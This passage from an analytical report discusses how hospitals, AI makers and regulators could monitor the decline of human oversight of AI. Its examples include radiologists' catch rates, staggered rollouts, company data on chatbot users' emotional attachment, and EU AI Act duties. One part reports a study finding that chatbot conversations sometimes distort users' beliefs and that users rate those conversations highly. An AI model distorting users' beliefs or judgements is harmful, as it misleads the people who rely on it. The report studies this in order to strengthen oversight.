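Two measures can also stay within their thresholds while the number of escaped errors rises. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 77% and the pace rises from 10 to 10.9 scans an hour, neither change triggers a response, but escaped errors rise from 4.0 to 5.0 per 100 hours, an increase of 25%. The hospital should therefore also calculate escaped errors per 100 hours and set a limit for them.

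#### False alarms

If the hospital checked all five measures every month, and each had a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, it would get about three false alarms a year. Staff who investigate three false alarms may check the fourth alarm less carefully. Waiting until a measure crosses its threshold two months in a row would cut this to about one false alarm every seven years, assuming each month's result is independent, but the hospital would respond to real changes a month later. That delay seems reasonable for an indirect measure such as time per report, but not for a catch rate below 70%, because a rate that low already means more harm than the hospital said it would accept.

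Comparing the measures also helps. If radiologists spend less time on each report but still catch 80% of seeded errors, they have probably become more efficient, and the hospital does not need to intervene.

Managers should avoid using these figures to rate individuals, because a radiologist who knows that the hospital rewards long reading times can leave an image open while doing something else.

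#### Choosing the response

If radiologists' unaided scores have fallen, switching off the AI could be the most dangerous response, though it may seem cautious, because patients would then depend entirely on the skill that has faded. A second reader who doesn't see the AI's draft would help protect patients while the radiologists practise.

The hospital should also decide in advance who can lower the quota. That person should not be responsible for the waiting list, because managers who need the extra scans can usually find a reason to wait for one more month of data.

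### Staggered rollout

A hospital that gives all its radiologists the AI on the same day loses the comparison group it needs to interpret their unaided scores. A staggered rollout keeps a comparison group until the last radiologists get the AI.

Suppose a group of 12 hospitals introduces the AI in four waves of three, three months apart and in random order. Just before the third wave starts, the first three hospitals have had the AI for six months and six hospitals are still waiting. If unaided scores have fallen from 80% to 73% in the first wave and from 80% to 78% in the waiting hospitals, the AI's estimated effect is a loss of 5 points, because scores fell 2 points even without it.

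In the Polish colonoscopy study, the centres became much busier at about the time the AI was introduced. If some centres had still been without it, researchers could have seen whether detection fell there too.

The random order matters because hospitals that volunteer to go first are probably the keenest on AI. Anthropic's staggered rollout of a change to its programming agent doesn't provide a good comparison. In August 2026 the company made automated checking the default for individuals and teams, but left it optional at first for enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it. Programmers at large companies differ from other users in many ways, so a later difference between the groups would be hard to interpret.

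The comparison also ends when the last wave starts. In this example, the group can compare at most nine months of exposure with none. If habits take a year to form, the waves have to be further apart, and patients at the last hospitals wait longer for whatever benefit the AI brings. With only three hospitals per wave, one unusual department could also distort the result.

### What AI companies publish

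Companies that run chatbots already have field data on hundreds of millions of people but have published few estimates from it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that roughly 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% would be at least 1.2 million people.

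OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially and that later figures may not be comparable. It also explains that a system for detecting rare cases has to tolerate some false positives. Suppose 0.15% of users are attached in this way, and the detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.22% of users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

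A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people appear every week, to nearly 8%, if different people appear each week. OpenAI could find out by following accounts over time, but outsiders can't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats OpenAI's figure, which suggests that few other estimates exist.

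Anthropic has published data with a similar gap. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four with two members from Anthropic, used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and suggest that different people may have started giving feedback.

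Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't see whether one person became more dependent over months. They also found that users rated the worrying conversations above average, so a company that monitors satisfaction would see nothing wrong and might even train its model to produce more of them.

Figures on what users do can be more informative. In June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Anthropic's programming agent had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. These figures are clear evidence that behaviour changed, but they don't show whether those users now catch fewer of the agent's errors.

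#### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can study what people post in public. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 137,154 posts in which signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers think their method could have detected the trend months before it became a public issue. They found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5, and contrasted this with an OpenAI estimate of 1.9%. But people who complain on Reddit aren't typical users, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Public posts are better for spotting a new problem early than for estimating its size.

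Outsiders can learn more when a company works with them. The New York Times reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment before it worked with MIT researchers. Together they surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. According to MIT Media Lab, the trial tested features such as the model's personality and whether people typed or spoke. People chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness could have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

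Without such cooperation, outsiders lack the most useful records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse incident reports that developers keep internally. A hospital buying an AI has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it can't see whether catch rates have fallen at other hospitals that use the AI.

Companies can't detect everything themselves either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) says that existing safety systems concentrate on overt harm, although harmful patterns may build up over weeks or months before that harm appears. OpenAI calls recognising risk that only becomes clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

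### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties for high-risk AI between the provider, here the maker, and the deployer, here the hospital. Three of its articles matter most:

- **Article 9** requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. These include risks from intended use as well as from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias.
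- **Article 72** requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, including data from deployers.

Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system according to the maker's instructions.

Because Article 9 covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, the maker can't avoid dealing with the hazard by calling skimming misuse. Article 14 looks weaker in practice, because awareness of automation bias doesn't guarantee a particular catch rate. Tesla told its drivers not to become complacent, but many of the drivers Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed became complacent anyway.

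The word "performance" in Article 72 is ambiguous. If it means only the AI's miss rate, the maker could comply while more errors reached patients' doctors. The better reading includes the catch rate, because the maker must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include effective human oversight. The European Commission could settle this in its guidance on post-market monitoring, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists among the documents the Commission must publish.

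The Act's rules on serious incidents won't fill the gap. Sidhu and colleagues explain that providers must report only after an incident or malfunction has led to serious harm, within 10 days if someone dies and within 15 days in most other cases. These deadlines can't be applied to a falling catch rate because there is no specific date to count from.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them for both providers and deployers. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The X-ray AI is a medical device, so it probably belongs to the second group. Until then, its maker must still follow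 EU medical device law, which has its own rules on surveillance after sale.

For systems already on the market by those dates, the duties generally apply only if the design later changes significantly. But the X-ray AI becomes more hazardous while its design stays the same, so this exemption could leave out the kind of system that most needs monitoring.

### Who should bear the duty

Radiologists can't monitor their own catch rates, because they don't know which errors they missed. They may not notice a loss of skill either, as the students in Bastani's experiment didn't. They can take part in tests and report problems, but making them responsible for detecting their own decline would, like a warning in the manual, rely on users to guard against the hazard themselves.

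The hospital is in a better position because it sets the quota, employs the radiologists and can run the tests. However, it benefits from a higher quota. A small hospital may also have too few radiologists to measure a change in the catch rate. If it had four, and each received 15 seeded errors per quarter, the catch rate would be based on only 60 errors and would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points.

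The maker can pool results from many hospitals, knows the AI's error rate and can change the design. It also chose to rely on the radiologist when it declared a certain number of misses acceptable, so it should have to show that this reliance is still justified. A maker could object that it doesn't control a hospital's quota and has no right to collect data on the hospital's staff. The maker also has a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly for problems.

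Making each party responsible for what it controls seems fairest. The maker would supply the seeded errors, combine the results and set the minimum catch rate. The hospital would run the tests, keep its pace within the tested range and send the maker figures for the department, not for named individuals. A regulator should also receive the combined results, because the maker and the hospital both have reasons to delay acting on them.

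This division doesn't work for a consumer chatbot, because no hospital stands between the company and the user. Only the company can follow the same people for months, so it must take on nearly all of the duty to monitor them.
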